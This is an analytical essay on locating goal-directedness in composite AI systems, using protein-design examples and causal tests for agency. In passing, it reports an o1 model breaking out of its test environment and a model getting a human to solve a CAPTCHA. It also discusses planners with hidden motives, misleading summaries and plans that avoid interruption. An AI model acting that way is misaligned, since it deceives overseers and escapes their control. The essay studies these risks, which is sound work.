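# One agent with AI tools, or many agents? Criteria for locating goal-directedness in a composite system

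## The question and three example systems

Many AI systems consist of several parts that work together. For example, a language model may call a calculator, search a database, start copies of itself with narrower instructions, and then combine the results. Such a composite system can be described as one agent with a set of tools or as several agents that cooperate. An agent is, roughly, a system whose choices depend on what they would bring about, and goal-directedness is the degree to which pursuing some outcome explains a system's behaviour. Researchers in philosophy, computer science and law have proposed rival criteria for locating goal-directedness in a composite system. These criteria can give different answers for the same system, and the answer affects how people judge the safety of advanced AI.

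A short exchange on the forum LessWrong shows how the disagreement arises. In 2023 Kaj Sotala, who has written a series of essays on the mind as a collection of parts, posted there about what that view implies for AI takeover, in which an AI system seizes control from people. A commenter, rorygreig, suggested that a powerful AI might begin as many sub-agents that merge under enough training. Sotala saw no realistic way for that to happen. He wrote that the parts could lose their outright contradictions, but that subsystems for thinking about nanotechnology and about social situations will work more efficiently as separate specialists than as a single unit. He also gave a physical reason. On one hypothesis about the human brain, novel decisions take time because the relevant memories sit in different networks, each of which Sotala counts as a sub-agent, and these networks have to take turns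 using a narrow channel to the neurons that accumulate evidence. He argued that any mind with a lot of memories will face some limit of that kind and will do much of its thinking in parallel.

The commenter rorygreig granted the points but asked how a mind of many sub-agents differs from a single agent with tools. The example was a person who works on protein folding with the help of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. To rorygreig this is one agent with a specialised tool, provided that a human can be treated as a single agent in the first place. When another participant asked what an AI on this pattern would look like, rorygreig described a central planner that has the goal, checks the state of the world against it, works out a strategy and assigns tasks so small that the helpers need little long-range planning. All the goal-directed work then happens in the planner.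 The commenter conceded that a more decentralised design might be more capable, but suggested that the planner might hold to a stable goal more consistently.

### Two meanings of "sub-agent"

Sotala and the commenter rorygreig could agree on every fact about how a mind is wired and still disagree about how many sub-agents it has. Sotala counts a part as a sub-agent if it is specialised, such as a memory network with its own perspective on a decision. For rorygreig, the important distinction is between parts that have their own goals and parts that don't, although the commenter words this loosely and at one point mentions "oracle" sub-agents that have no goals.

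Sotala's summary for the Alignment Forum uses both meanings. Sub-agents can be independently acting components with varying goals and beliefs, or "more passive entities", such as sets of beliefs that a single system consults one at a time. The wide usage is also old. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, described the mind as a society of "agents". *Examining the Society of Mind* explains that each of these agents is on the scale of a simple subroutine or data structure in a computer program.

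Here, a sub-agent is a part with its own goals within a larger system. The wide usage makes the question "one agent or many?" too easy to answer, because any system with a division of labour then contains many. Another participant in the LessWrong thread remarked that, technically, every cell in the human body is a sub-agent, which is hard to deny on the wide usage. The narrow usage also separates two kinds of failure. A memory network that only stores and returns facts may return false ones, while a part with its own goals may choose its outputs to serve those goals at the expense of the system that relies on it.

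Sotala also imagines subsystems that would be sub-agents in the narrow sense. In his example, the nanotechnology subsystem of an AI keeps most of the system's attention long after its work has stopped being useful, and other subsystems may have an incentive to capture whatever allocates that attention. But his argument from efficiency and bandwidth supports only the claim that a large mind will have many specialised parts. It leaves open whether any of them has a goal.

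The narrow usage is harder to apply, because a system diagram shows the components but not which of them have goals. Identifying those requires a test, and most of the difficulty lies in choosing one.

### Basic terms

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a firm and a rock to explain that an agent's choices depend on their effects. A firm sets the price of its product to maximise profit, and it would probably set a different price if it learned that its customers reacted to prices differently. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it isn't that size because of its effect on the water.

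Other definitions are wider or narrower than this. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition, cited in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, including a thermostat. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) applies the word to any software component that receives a prompt and returns a response, with or without access to tools, and acknowledges that the field has not settled on a usage. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) requires an agent to have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue objectives by planning over several steps, and keep an internal state up to date. A language model that answers each question with no memory of the last one is an agent by the prompt-and-response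 definition, but its lack of state is enough to fail the stricter one, whatever its goals.

Even a good definition will leave borderline cases. Sotala's *Sequence introduction* treats an agent as something that one can usefully model as having beliefs and goals. It calls this model a leaky abstraction, a programmer's term for a simplification that hides the underlying details only up to a point. That is one reason to treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree.

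A tool is a part that another system uses for its own ends and that has no goal for how its output is used. How sophisticated something is does not determine whether it is a tool. AlphaFold is far more complicated than a spade but is still plausibly a tool. Kenton and colleagues remark that humans may be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and open to manipulation like tools in others.

Software developers use these words more freely. To them, a tool is anything an AI agent can call in order to act, including another AI agent. Cloudflare's *Agents as tools*, a page of product documentation, explains how one chat agent can dispatch another, and it presents the dispatched process both as a tool and as a "real sub-agent" with its own storage, messages and tools. The page describes how the software is built, and separate storage is no evidence of a separate goal. The neutral term worker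 means a language-model process with a subtask to carry out, whether that process is a tool or a sub-agent. An orchestrator is the process that divides a task, hands out the pieces and combines the results.

The next two terms come from decision theory. A policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A chemist, for example, might have the policy of altering a protein wherever its predicted shape looks unreliable and leaving the rest alone. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When the result of a choice is uncertain, its expected utility is the sum of the possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a successful drug is worth 10 to an agent, a useful laboratory reagent 4 and a failure 0. A design with a 30% chance of becoming a drug and a 70% chance of failure has an expected utility of 3,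 so the agent will prefer a design that is certain to give the reagent, which has an expected utility of 4. Few real systems contain such a table of numbers, so an observer usually has to infer a utility function from behaviour, if one fits at all.

Goals also differ in why an agent has them. An agent wants a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* distinguishes the usual worry, that an AI would seek power because power helps to cause some other outcome, from the less central worry that it would value power terminally. The two kinds of goal can lead to the same behavior for a long time. But when the means stops serving the end, an agent drops an instrumental goal and keeps a terminal one. The same distinction applies inside a composite system. An orchestrator that orders a literature search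 wants the search as a means to something else. The worker that runs it may want a thorough search for its own sake, may adjust the search to what the orchestrator needs, or may have no real goal at all.

### Three systems that design proteins

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and much of what a protein can do depends on its shape. A structure predictor takes the amino acid sequence as input. AlphaFold 3 users can also enter details such as chemical modifications and the molecules the protein interacts with, as *Analysing protein complexes in plant science* describes. The predictor outputs a predicted position for each atom and, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid.

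Three imaginary systems, simpler than real ones, each use such a predictor to design a protein that binds to a chosen target in the body. They differ in how much decision-making happens outside the centre.

System A is a planner, either a person or a language model, that sends sequences to a structure predictor. The planner proposes a sequence, reads the predicted shape and confidence scores, changes the sequence where the shape looks wrong, and repeats until it has a design worth making in a laboratory. The predictor handles one sequence at a time and retains nothing between calls. Its output would be the same whether the planner wanted a medicine or a poison. This is rorygreig's example of the person with AlphaFold, and it has real counterparts. *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (Teneggi, 2026) pairs a language model with an established design program, and *AutoBinder Agent* (2026) has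 a language model call AlphaFold 3 among other tools.

In System B, the planner is an orchestrator that hands written subtasks to temporary language-model workers, each with its own tools. It might write to one worker, "Find the places on the target where a protein could attach," and to another, "Suggest ten variants of this sequence that are less likely to clump together." Each worker decides which tools to call, in what order, and when it has finished. It then sends back a report and ceases to exist. rorygreig's central planner and the research feature of Anthropic's Claude both have this structure. Willison, a software developer, describes the Claude feature as an agent that plans the research and works with other agents, where "agent" means a language model that uses tools in a loop.

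System B covers a wide range of cases because its workers can have more or less to decide. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* describes a continuum from components that perform one narrow function, such as filling in the settings of a single tool, to components that choose among many functions and carry out the choice. A worker at the narrow end is close to the predictor in System A. At the other end, a worker has a task, a choice of means and some way to tell whether it has succeeded, which is much of what people look for in an agent, though it has these for perhaps ten minutes.

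System C is a set of persistent agents with separate memories and separately scored objectives that must agree on a design. The simplest version has two agents, one scored on how strongly the protein binds to the target and the other on how easily a factory could produce it. The system can submit a design only when both accept it. Each agent remembers earlier projects, including how the other behaved in them. Published systems such as ProtAgents, which *Can agents reliably design therapeutic antibodies?* (2026) lists among multi-agent frameworks, give specialised agents roles such as planner or optimiser. Dividing roles does not by itself make a system a System C, because the specialists may all work towards one common score.

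Suppose System C has two candidates left. Design P scores 0.9 for binding and 0.2 for manufacture, and design Q scores 0.6 and 0.8. The binding agent prefers P and the manufacturing agent prefers Q. If they pick the design with the higher total score, they choose Q (1.4 against 1.1). If binding counts three times as much, perhaps because the binding agent is the better negotiator, they choose P (2.9 against 2.6). We can't predict the result from either agent's utility function without knowing something about how they reach agreement. Systems A and B could also arrive at P or Q, so the finished protein is poor evidence of which kind of system designed it.

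### Parts, wholes and numbers

The phrase "one agent or many" conflates three questions. The first is whether a particular part, such as a worker in System B, is an agent. The second is whether the whole system is an agent. The third is how many agents there are, which requires a view on where one agent stops and the next begins.

Whether the parts of a system are agents does not settle whether the whole is one. Kenton and colleagues note that AI systems trained by reinforcement (trial and reward) can be goal-directed as a whole even when their components are not agents. It is also possible for the parts to be agents when the whole is not. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) proposes to call a group an agent when treating it as one predicts what the group does. Take two versions of System C with the same members, who are equally good candidates for agency in both. In one, the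 members reliably find the compromise with the highest sum of scores, and an observer who knows this can predict the group's choice as if a single agent had made it. In the other, the choice goes to whichever member makes the last proposal, and no single objective predicts much.

The number of agents is a separate matter again, partly because it depends on boundaries. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, calls the question of which parts belong together the problem of identity, and he treats it apart from the question of goals. An animal's leg and the rest of its body form one thing more convincingly than the leg and part of a nearby tree trunk do. Biehl's proposed criterion is that every part of an entity should make every other part more probable. In symbols, if one divides a pattern $x$ into parts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then

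$$p(x) > p(x_1)\,p(x_2)\cdots p(x_n)$$

must hold for every possible division, so that the parts occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Soap bubbles pass, since half a bubble hardly ever exists for more than an instant, and a soap bubble is not an agent. A boundary of this kind picks out candidates for agency and leaves the rest to a further test. Biehl offers formal definitions of perception and action for such entities and none of goal-directedness.

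Having more agents also doesn't make a system more agentic. *Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises European regulators for defining "agentic" AI as a system of several agents. On that paper's account, a single language model that runs in a loop, with permission to execute code and change a live database, is highly agentic. A group of models that only pass messages to one another may have very little effect on the world.

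Copies make agents harder to count. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap models to probe the router. The original and its copies could be eighteen agents, since each has its own task and memory, or one agent, since all began as the same program. The small models might also be agents, or only parts of the larger system. System C raises the same difficulty with only two members. If each member is an agent and the pair also behaves like one, the total is one, two or three, depending on whether we count the pair, the members or both. People already count companies in different ways, treating a company as one party when it signs a contract but counting its employees separately when it pays wages.

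## Where the goal sits among an agent's functions

One way to find which component of a system has the goal is to list what else an agent needs and ask which of those things another component could supply. *Decomposing Agency* (Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, 2024), an essay in Cotton-Barratt's newsletter *Strange Cities*, does this with four functions.

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas give the example of a person who wants a cup of tea. The wish for tea is the *goal*. Hands and legs give the person *implementation capacity*, the ability to act in the world. Knowing where the kettle is and what making tea involves is *situational awareness*. *Planning capacity* is the ability to choose actions that further the goal, such as going downstairs and putting the kettle on. In a person, the four may be tangled together. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas claim only that an effective agent needs all of them in some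 form, and that some possible agents keep them in separate components. They call whatever connects the components *scaffolding*.

It is easy to confuse planning capacity with having a goal. The essay treats planning capacity as a function that takes a description of a situation $s$ and a goal $g$ and returns a description of an action $a$:

$$a = f(s, g)$$

Google Maps finds a route to whatever destination the user types in, and it finds equally good routes to a hospital and an airport. So a system can plan well towards a goal without having that goal.

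### Four ways to divide the work

A *planning advisor* supplies only the planning. The person who consults it describes the situation, says what they want and carries out the advice. Coaches and therapists often work like this. People can use ChatGPT in the same way, since it can suggest a course of action but can't observe the user's circumstances for itself.

A *planning oracle* also supplies situational awareness. Management consultants do this, as does a doctor who runs tests and prescribes a treatment for the patient to follow at home. The party with the goal can have little agency of its own. A publicly traded company, considered as a legal entity, has the goal of maximising shareholder value but cannot think about it. Its board of directors works out what to do, and the company then formally does it, for instance by appointing a chief executive.

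An *agentic tool* carries out a task and does some of the thinking that the task requires. A spade only helps with the carrying out, but a voice assistant that books a restaurant for someone with an unusual diet has to find out what is available and choose. Many jobs have this structure. A web developer working to a design brief may not know why the client wants the site, but the client still expects them to deal with problems along the way. The developer knows the local details, while the client chose the task based on a broader view of the situation.

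Finally, an *autonomous agent* can act for a passive principal, someone who supplies only a goal. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas give the examples of a doctor treating a patient in a coma and the executor of a will. They add that much of the discussion of aligned superintelligence seems to assume such an arrangement.

The essay doesn't offer a test for counting agents, and one of its authors wrote a year later that it raises many more questions than it answers. But its divisions suggest that a part is a tool if it supplies functions while the goal comes from elsewhere.

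In one sense, every goal "comes from elsewhere." Evolution shaped human desires, and a programmer decides what a chess engine aims at. The executor of a will takes over a dead person's goals, yet it would be odd to call the executor that person's tool. The web developer differs from the executor because the client can still change the goal. If the client sells the business and cancels the site, a developer working only for the client's ends will stop. On a stricter reading, then, a part is a tool as long as something outside it sets the goal and can keep resetting it. Written goals can allow for this because, as the essay points out, they can include instructions about when to come back and ask, just as a manager's instructions to a subordinate can.

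### From one prediction to an approved drug

The criterion is easiest to apply when the request is narrow. The table lists six requests that someone might make of a helper in protein design, each broader than the last. The columns show what the helper has to do for itself.

| Request | Plan over several steps | Watch the world | Choose major subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Return the structure of this sequence. | No | No | No |
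| 2. Suggest ten variants that should fold more reliably. | No | No | No |
| 3. Design a protein that binds to this target, according to the structure predictor. | Yes | No | No |
| 4. Design one that binds in the laboratory, and revise it if it fails. | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5. Find a drug for this disease. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Find a drug and get it approved. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first request is for a fact, and the second is for a plan the helper can produce in one go. Planning over time begins with the third, because each new sequence depends on how the last one scored and the helper has to decide when to stop. The helper also sets itself small subgoals, such as repairing one badly folded region, but it only needs to look at the predictor's output. For the fourth request, the helper has to notice when the cells in the laboratory produce too little of the protein or when the protein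 clumps together in the test tube.

In the fifth request, the helper chooses which part of the body to target, what kind of molecule to try and when to abandon a line of work. The sixth also involves investors, trial volunteers and regulators, and takes years. Its subgoals include raising money and keeping the regulator's confidence, which would also help with many other goals.

On a literal reading of the criterion, the helper is a tool in all six cases, because the request always comes from the user. But the user specifies less of the goal in each successive case. The last request leaves open which disease the drug should treat, which side effects are acceptable and what a patient should pay, so a helper that settles these questions sets part of the goal.

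Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, models how this could reverse the roles. Person, tool and environment are all the same kind of object in the model: something that reads inputs and writes outputs by way of an internal state. The person and the tool each have capacities for memory, for operations and for policy, and the policy here includes the goal. By definition the agent is whichever of them holds the policy and sets the goal. Krakauer writes $H(G) > 0$ for an uncertain goal, where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the goal is known exactly. With $c^M$, $c^O$ and $c^\Pi$ for the three capacities, and subscripts for the human and the tool, the condition for a reversal is

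$$H(G) > 0, \qquad c_t^M \ge c_h^M, \qquad c_t^O \ge c_h^O, \qquad c_t^\Pi > c_h^\Pi$$

When this is true, the pair will reach the goal soonest if the tool holds the policy. Krakauer infers that the tool becomes the agent and the person its instrument. The person may be unable to take the role back, because that would require learning a model too large for a human mind.

The weak point is the step from "the tool would get there sooner" to "the tool will take over the policy". A person who cares which drug results might keep the decision and accept the delay. Krakauer matches much of the wider model to published studies, for example on pilots and satellite navigation, but those studies are about people losing skills they no longer practise and don't show a goal passing from a person to a tool.

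Broad tasks also tend to spread the goal across components for a practical reason. A reader of *Decomposing Agency* observed that some kinds of situational awareness suit some goals better than others, and that capable agents make plans to improve their awareness. A helper deciding which laboratory test to run, for example, needs to know what the result is for. The reader therefore expected components that had adapted to one another to work better than an arbitrary mixture, and thought experience with bureaucracies supported this. If so, an orchestrator will have to tell its helpers a good deal about its goal to get good work from them. A helper can know the goal without having it, but it can't weigh the goal against anything else if it knows nothing about it.

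### Planning and ulterior motives

The criterion also assumes that a helper plans without goals of its own. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think this is possible in principle. People can work out how they would break into a house without wanting to, and anyone preparing for an adversary has to plan from the adversary's point of view. A planner with an ulterior motive would instead compute something like $f(s, g, g')$, where $g'$ is a goal the user never entered. For example, a protein-design advisor with a slight preference for being consulted again might recommend designs that need repeated adjustment.

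According to the essay, developers could conceivably struggle to build strong, general planning capacity without introducing some $g'$ by accident. Users may also worry that a developer has put one in on purpose. The essay treats fixed limits on the kinds of plan a system will suggest as a much smaller concern. A friend who would never recommend anything illegal gives biased advice, but that bias is unlikely to lead to an attempt to gain power.

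*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more pessimistic. It argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whatever the developers intended. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another OpenAI model that thought up a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle websites use to keep programs out. Both models chose subgoals that nobody had given them, but fixing the tests helped o1 with the task it already had. The o1 episode is therefore good evidence that effective planners choose their own subgoals, but much weaker evidence that they acquire new final goals.

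### When the best plan is to let the tool act

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished "tool" AI from "agent" AI. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity $P$. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, whereas the agent carries out the action, so the distinction does not depend on where the goal comes from. Of the four functions, the tool lacks implementation capacity. Karnofsky thought that highly capable AI could and should work as a tool, with a person reading the options and choosing.

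Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, gives a reason to doubt that the arrangement would last. The AI has to find a plan that makes good use of its user's resources, such as money and influence. The AI is itself one of those resources, and may be the most capable one. For almost any goal, then, the best plan will be some version of "turn me into an agent with that goal". This might not be explicit in the plan, which could be a complicated scheme that makes the AI an agent as a side effect, or one that requires the user to come back for advice at every stage. An ordinary, small-scale example is a protein search in which every round has to wait a day for a person to read the results. The most efficient plan may well be a script that lets the software run the search by itself overnight.

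The argument doesn't require the AI to want anything. In an earlier post, *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong grants that the AI may have no preferences but argues that its plans "will have preferences for using the AI in future". He also doubts that the user's veto would help much, because realistic plans consist of steps like funding a particular laboratory or sending a particular email, and the user has to rely on the AI's summary of their combined effect. He thinks specifying a good summary is nearly the whole problem.

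Readers objected that one can tell an AI to do a finite task and stop, and that an AI that built a successor to continue the task would be disobeying the instruction to stop. One of them remarked that someone who asks Google Maps for the way to Tunbridge Wells doesn't get the route to Timbuktu. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" restricts what the AI does after suggesting a plan, but not what the plan contains.

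A more relevant exchange, under the earlier post, concerns what the AI scores. If the AI scores each plan by what would happen if someone carried it out, and then reports the scores, the scoring does not favor a slanted report. If it instead scores the act of reporting, by predicting how the user will react to what it writes, misleading summaries can score highest. Armstrong's point about efficient plans applies to both designs, but his worry about deception applies mostly to the second.

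If the user accepts the plan, the AI gains the ability to implement plans and keeps the goal it was given. By this section's criterion, it changes from a planning oracle to an agentic tool. On the stricter reading, it becomes an agent only if the user can no longer change the goal. This is a real possibility because a plan may well score higher if nobody can interrupt it.

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people will give AIs more freedom to act even if no AI recommends it. One reason is that waiting for humans limits speed. If a person accounts for a fraction $h$ of the time a process takes, perfecting everything else can make the process at most $1/h$ times faster. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for a human can thus at most double its speed through other improvements. The human contribution may also shrink to nothing. In "advanced chess",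 where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By around 2007, Gwern writes, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Gwern's other reason is that agents will be better even at the tasks people assign to tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it should do as well as a tool where action is useless and better where action helps. Gwern acknowledges that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration. Good statistical evidence supports part of the claim. An experiment that allocates more of its measurements to the cases that prove hard to estimate can be at least 50% more efficient than one that divides them evenly.

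However, Gwern uses "agency" broadly, to include choosing which data to learn from, how long to compute and which part of an input to concentrate on. A protein structure predictor that spent extra computation on difficult regions would be more agentic in this sense, but it would still have no goal about how anyone used the structure. So Gwern makes a strong case that planning and implementation will move into AI systems, but he gives much less reason to think that goals will move with them, except through the vague requests that already leave part of the goal to the helper.

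### Services without a central agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, whose work was a major inspiration for Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, described how very capable AI could take the form of many services with bounded tasks, which people could combine to do general work without ever building a unified agent. Drexler doesn't dismiss the worry about agents, and in a later passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he writes that the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated".

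The sixth request in the table shows how the proposal could work. One service ranks possible targets, a second designs proteins that bind to them, a third predicts toxicity and a fourth drafts documents for the regulator. People decide what to pass from one to the next. Together the services can do most of the work of getting a drug approved, though none of them has that as its task. This is a good counterexample to the claim that broad capability requires a single agent.

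It is a less complete answer to Gwern, because the people at the junctions now slow the process down. If the developers replace them with a script that passes each result along and starts again after every rejection, the whole system may pursue approval quite persistently, although none of the services does. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Decomposing Agency* raised a similar case, in which an oracle is connected to something that can act, say in content recommendation, and the combination may work to keep some quantity steady. With enough optimisation power, it could cause strange and harmful distortions without any drive to preserve itself.

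Goals can therefore appear in the whole without appearing in any part. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit is interested in systems where both the whole and its parts have goals, such as a corporation and its departments. He calls the whole a superagent and the parts subagents. Like Sotala, he counts something as an agent if it is useful to model it as one. He would like a mathematical theory of superagents and their subagents, and suggests that it could apply inside a single AI, where one part might track helpfulness to the user and another harmlessness.

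One reader asked whether the key question is just whether the top-level agent is aligned. The answer in the thread was that the top level need not be the powerful one. For example, a university's Tea Appreciation Society is a superagent with only a little agency. The first AI with general human-level ability would probably be composite in the way a human mind is, so one could reasonably model it the same way.

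The reader then objected to the comparison itself, arguing that a composite of agents is a very poor model of the human mind and that the idea is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. An AI built around a language model will have components with different capabilities and tendencies, but these do not make a component an agent. The reader allowed that one can describe such a system as a group of agents, but thought the description was of little use.

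The earlier answer doesn't really meet this objection, because it assumes that the model of the human mind is a good one. Kulveit's own standard is usefulness, so he would have to show that describing subagents lets us predict something that describing specialised components does not. Until then, the four functions at least make the disagreement more precise. A component can supply awareness, implementation and even some planning without having a goal, and the reader thinks most components will be like this.

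### Systems A, B and C

In System A, the predictor provides some of the situational awareness but makes no plans. Its output doesn't depend on what the planner wants the protein for, so it is clearly a tool. If the planner is a person, System A is one agent with a tool.

If the planner is a language model, the number of agents depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The model got its goal from someone. If that person can still redirect it, the model is an agentic tool and the software on its own contains no agent, but the software and the person together form one. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas note that when an agent pays others for services, it is similarly unclear whether the hired systems count as part of a larger agent.

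The same caveat applies to the orchestrator in System B. Relative to the orchestrator, the workers are agentic tools, at least when their instructions are narrow. An instruction to suggest ten variants of a sequence is similar to the second request in the table, while an instruction to find a promising target and pursue it is much closer to the fifth and leaves the worker to decide part of what counts as success. System B is therefore one agent with tools when the instructions are narrow, and becomes more like several agents as they get vaguer. The instructions won't reveal whether a worker has an ulterior motive, since a worker without one could have received the same text. Detecting the motive would require seeing how the worker's choices change when their consequences do.

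The case for more than one agent is clearest in System C. Each member plans how to get its own preferred design accepted, and neither can reset the other's objective. The system's designers wrote both scoring rules, so on the loose reading the members are the designers' tools. But on the stricter reading they are two agents, provided the designers leave the rules alone while the project runs. The stricter reading doesn't settle whether the pair as a whole has a goal. The members may reliably reach a compromise between binding and ease of manufacture, but neither has that compromise as its goal, so it can't be located in any component.

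## A causal test for whether a part is an agent

One way to detect a worker's ulterior motive is to change what its choices lead to. Kenton and colleagues use this idea to define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that would charge a different price if it had different customers is therefore an agent, but a rock in a pipe isn't, because it would behave the same way whatever its effects. Their paper also describes a series of experiments that, under certain assumptions, let an experimenter identify the agents in a system and their goals without knowing beforehand which parts make decisions.

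### Variables and mechanisms

The experiments produce a causal graph. Each node is a variable, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if changing the first changes the second while everything else stays fixed. Changing a variable here means *intervening* on it, or setting its value from outside regardless of its usual causes. A barometer's needle moves with the weather, but pushing the needle to "storm" doesn't bring rain, so no arrow runs from the needle to the weather.

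Kenton and colleagues pair every ordinary, or *object-level*, variable $V$ with a *mechanism* $\tilde V$, the rule that fixes how $V$ depends on its causes. When $V$ is a decision, $\tilde V$ is the policy behind it. Causal modelers usually assume that mechanisms are independent of one another. For example, the law that makes air colder at higher altitudes is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. Policies are an exception, because a good policy depends on how the rest of the world works. An arrow from one mechanism to another is therefore a possible sign of an agent.

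The two kinds of variable call for different interventions. Moving a mouse's food once, after the mouse has set off, changes an object-level variable, and the mouse can't adapt. Moving the food every day changes a mechanism, and the mouse can learn where to go. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) describes this as the difference between intervening after agents have chosen their policies and intervening before.

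### The mouse on the ice

In the paper's main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it chose to go with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slides to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. So the choice $D$ affects the position $X$, which affects the utility $U$.

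A mouse that chooses right can succeed in two ways. It can arrive on the right and find the cheese there, or it can slip to the left on one of the rare days when the cheese is on that side:

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

Choosing left gives the remaining 0.30. The table shows what happens when the experimenter changes the ice, the cheese or both.

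| Chance of going where it chooses | Chance the cheese is on the right | Success going right | Success going left | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

If the mouse learns to go left after the cheese moves, its policy depends on where the cheese usually is. A toy mouse that always rolls right would do just as well under the original conditions, so we have to move the cheese to tell them apart.

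The change has to be big enough to alter which action is best. If the chance of cheese on the right falls only from 0.9 to 0.6, going right still succeeds 55% of the time, and a perfectly rational mouse will still go right. The mouse also needs a way to detect the change, such as repeated trials. A part that doesn't respond may have no goal, or it may not have detected the change.

### From experiments to a count of agents

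The procedure starts by looking for arrows. The experimenter picks two variables, holds all the others fixed, changes one of the pair and checks whether the other responds. For two mechanisms $\tilde W$ and $\tilde V$, with $R$ standing for everything else, there is an arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ if, for some values,

$$P(\tilde V \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde W = w,\, R = r)) \neq P(\tilde V \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde W = w',\, R = r))$$

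where "do" marks an intervention. In the mouse's case this gives an arrow to its policy from the ice and another from the location of the cheese.

The mouse adapts to both the ice and the cheese but wants only the cheese. The experimenter establishes this by cutting downstream effects. If the mouse learns that it will now get cheese equally often wherever it ends up, it stops adapting to the ice because its position no longer matters. Its response to the ice was therefore only instrumental. Its response to the cheese can't disappear in this way, because nothing in the model lies downstream of getting the cheese.

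A further check is to cut the effects of the decision itself. If a conveyor belt carries the mouse to the right whatever it chooses, the mouse has no reason to adapt its choice to anything. If its policy still changed with the location of the cheese, that would be for some other reason. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow *terminal* if it remains when the effects downstream of the supposed goal are cut, but disappears when the decision has no effects.

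A terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of a utility to the mechanism of a decision. The experimenter marks these arrows, then gives each connected cluster of decisions and utilities its own colour. Each colour represents one agent. A robot that makes two moves, either of which a person may override, counts as one agent because both moves serve the same utility. A simple chain in which $X$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $Z$ contains no agents, because no mechanism responds to any other.

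*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related test for whether an agent intends a particular outcome. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good were that outcome guaranteed. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. He would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it. The same test can separate a worker's goals from its side effects. A worker might run up a large computing bill without intending to, in which case it would work the same way even if the bill were guaranteed.

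The procedure needs many experiments. In a comment, Kenton roughly estimated that the work grows with the square of the number of variables, as the number of pairs does. However, the published procedure also goes through the possible settings of all the other variables. With ten two-valued variables, there are 90 ordered pairs, and each may need checking under 256 settings of the other eight.

### What the procedure assumes

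Kenton and colleagues prove that the method recovers the right agents under five assumptions:

1. Each connected cluster of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
2. Every agent plays a best response in every situation, including the ones the experimenter creates.
3. An agent breaks ties between equally good policies in the same way every time, so it never switches without a reason.
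4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way at all.

The abstract of the later journal version, reprinted as *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, adds that the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". The paper treats the assumption about clusters as restrictive and the others as more benign. That seems right for simulated mice, but the other assumptions seem less benign for systems built from language models.

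The assumption about clusters fails whenever two agents want the same thing. The paper's example is a person and a robot that share a utility function that only the person knows. All their decisions connect to one utility, so the algorithm colours them as one agent. The assumption also fails for an agent whose choice affects its own utility only through someone else's reaction. For example, a shop's generous refund policy may cost money on every refund but pay for itself because customers who know about it buy more. The algorithm can overlook such an agent because it holds the other agent's policy fixed while it looks for a response.

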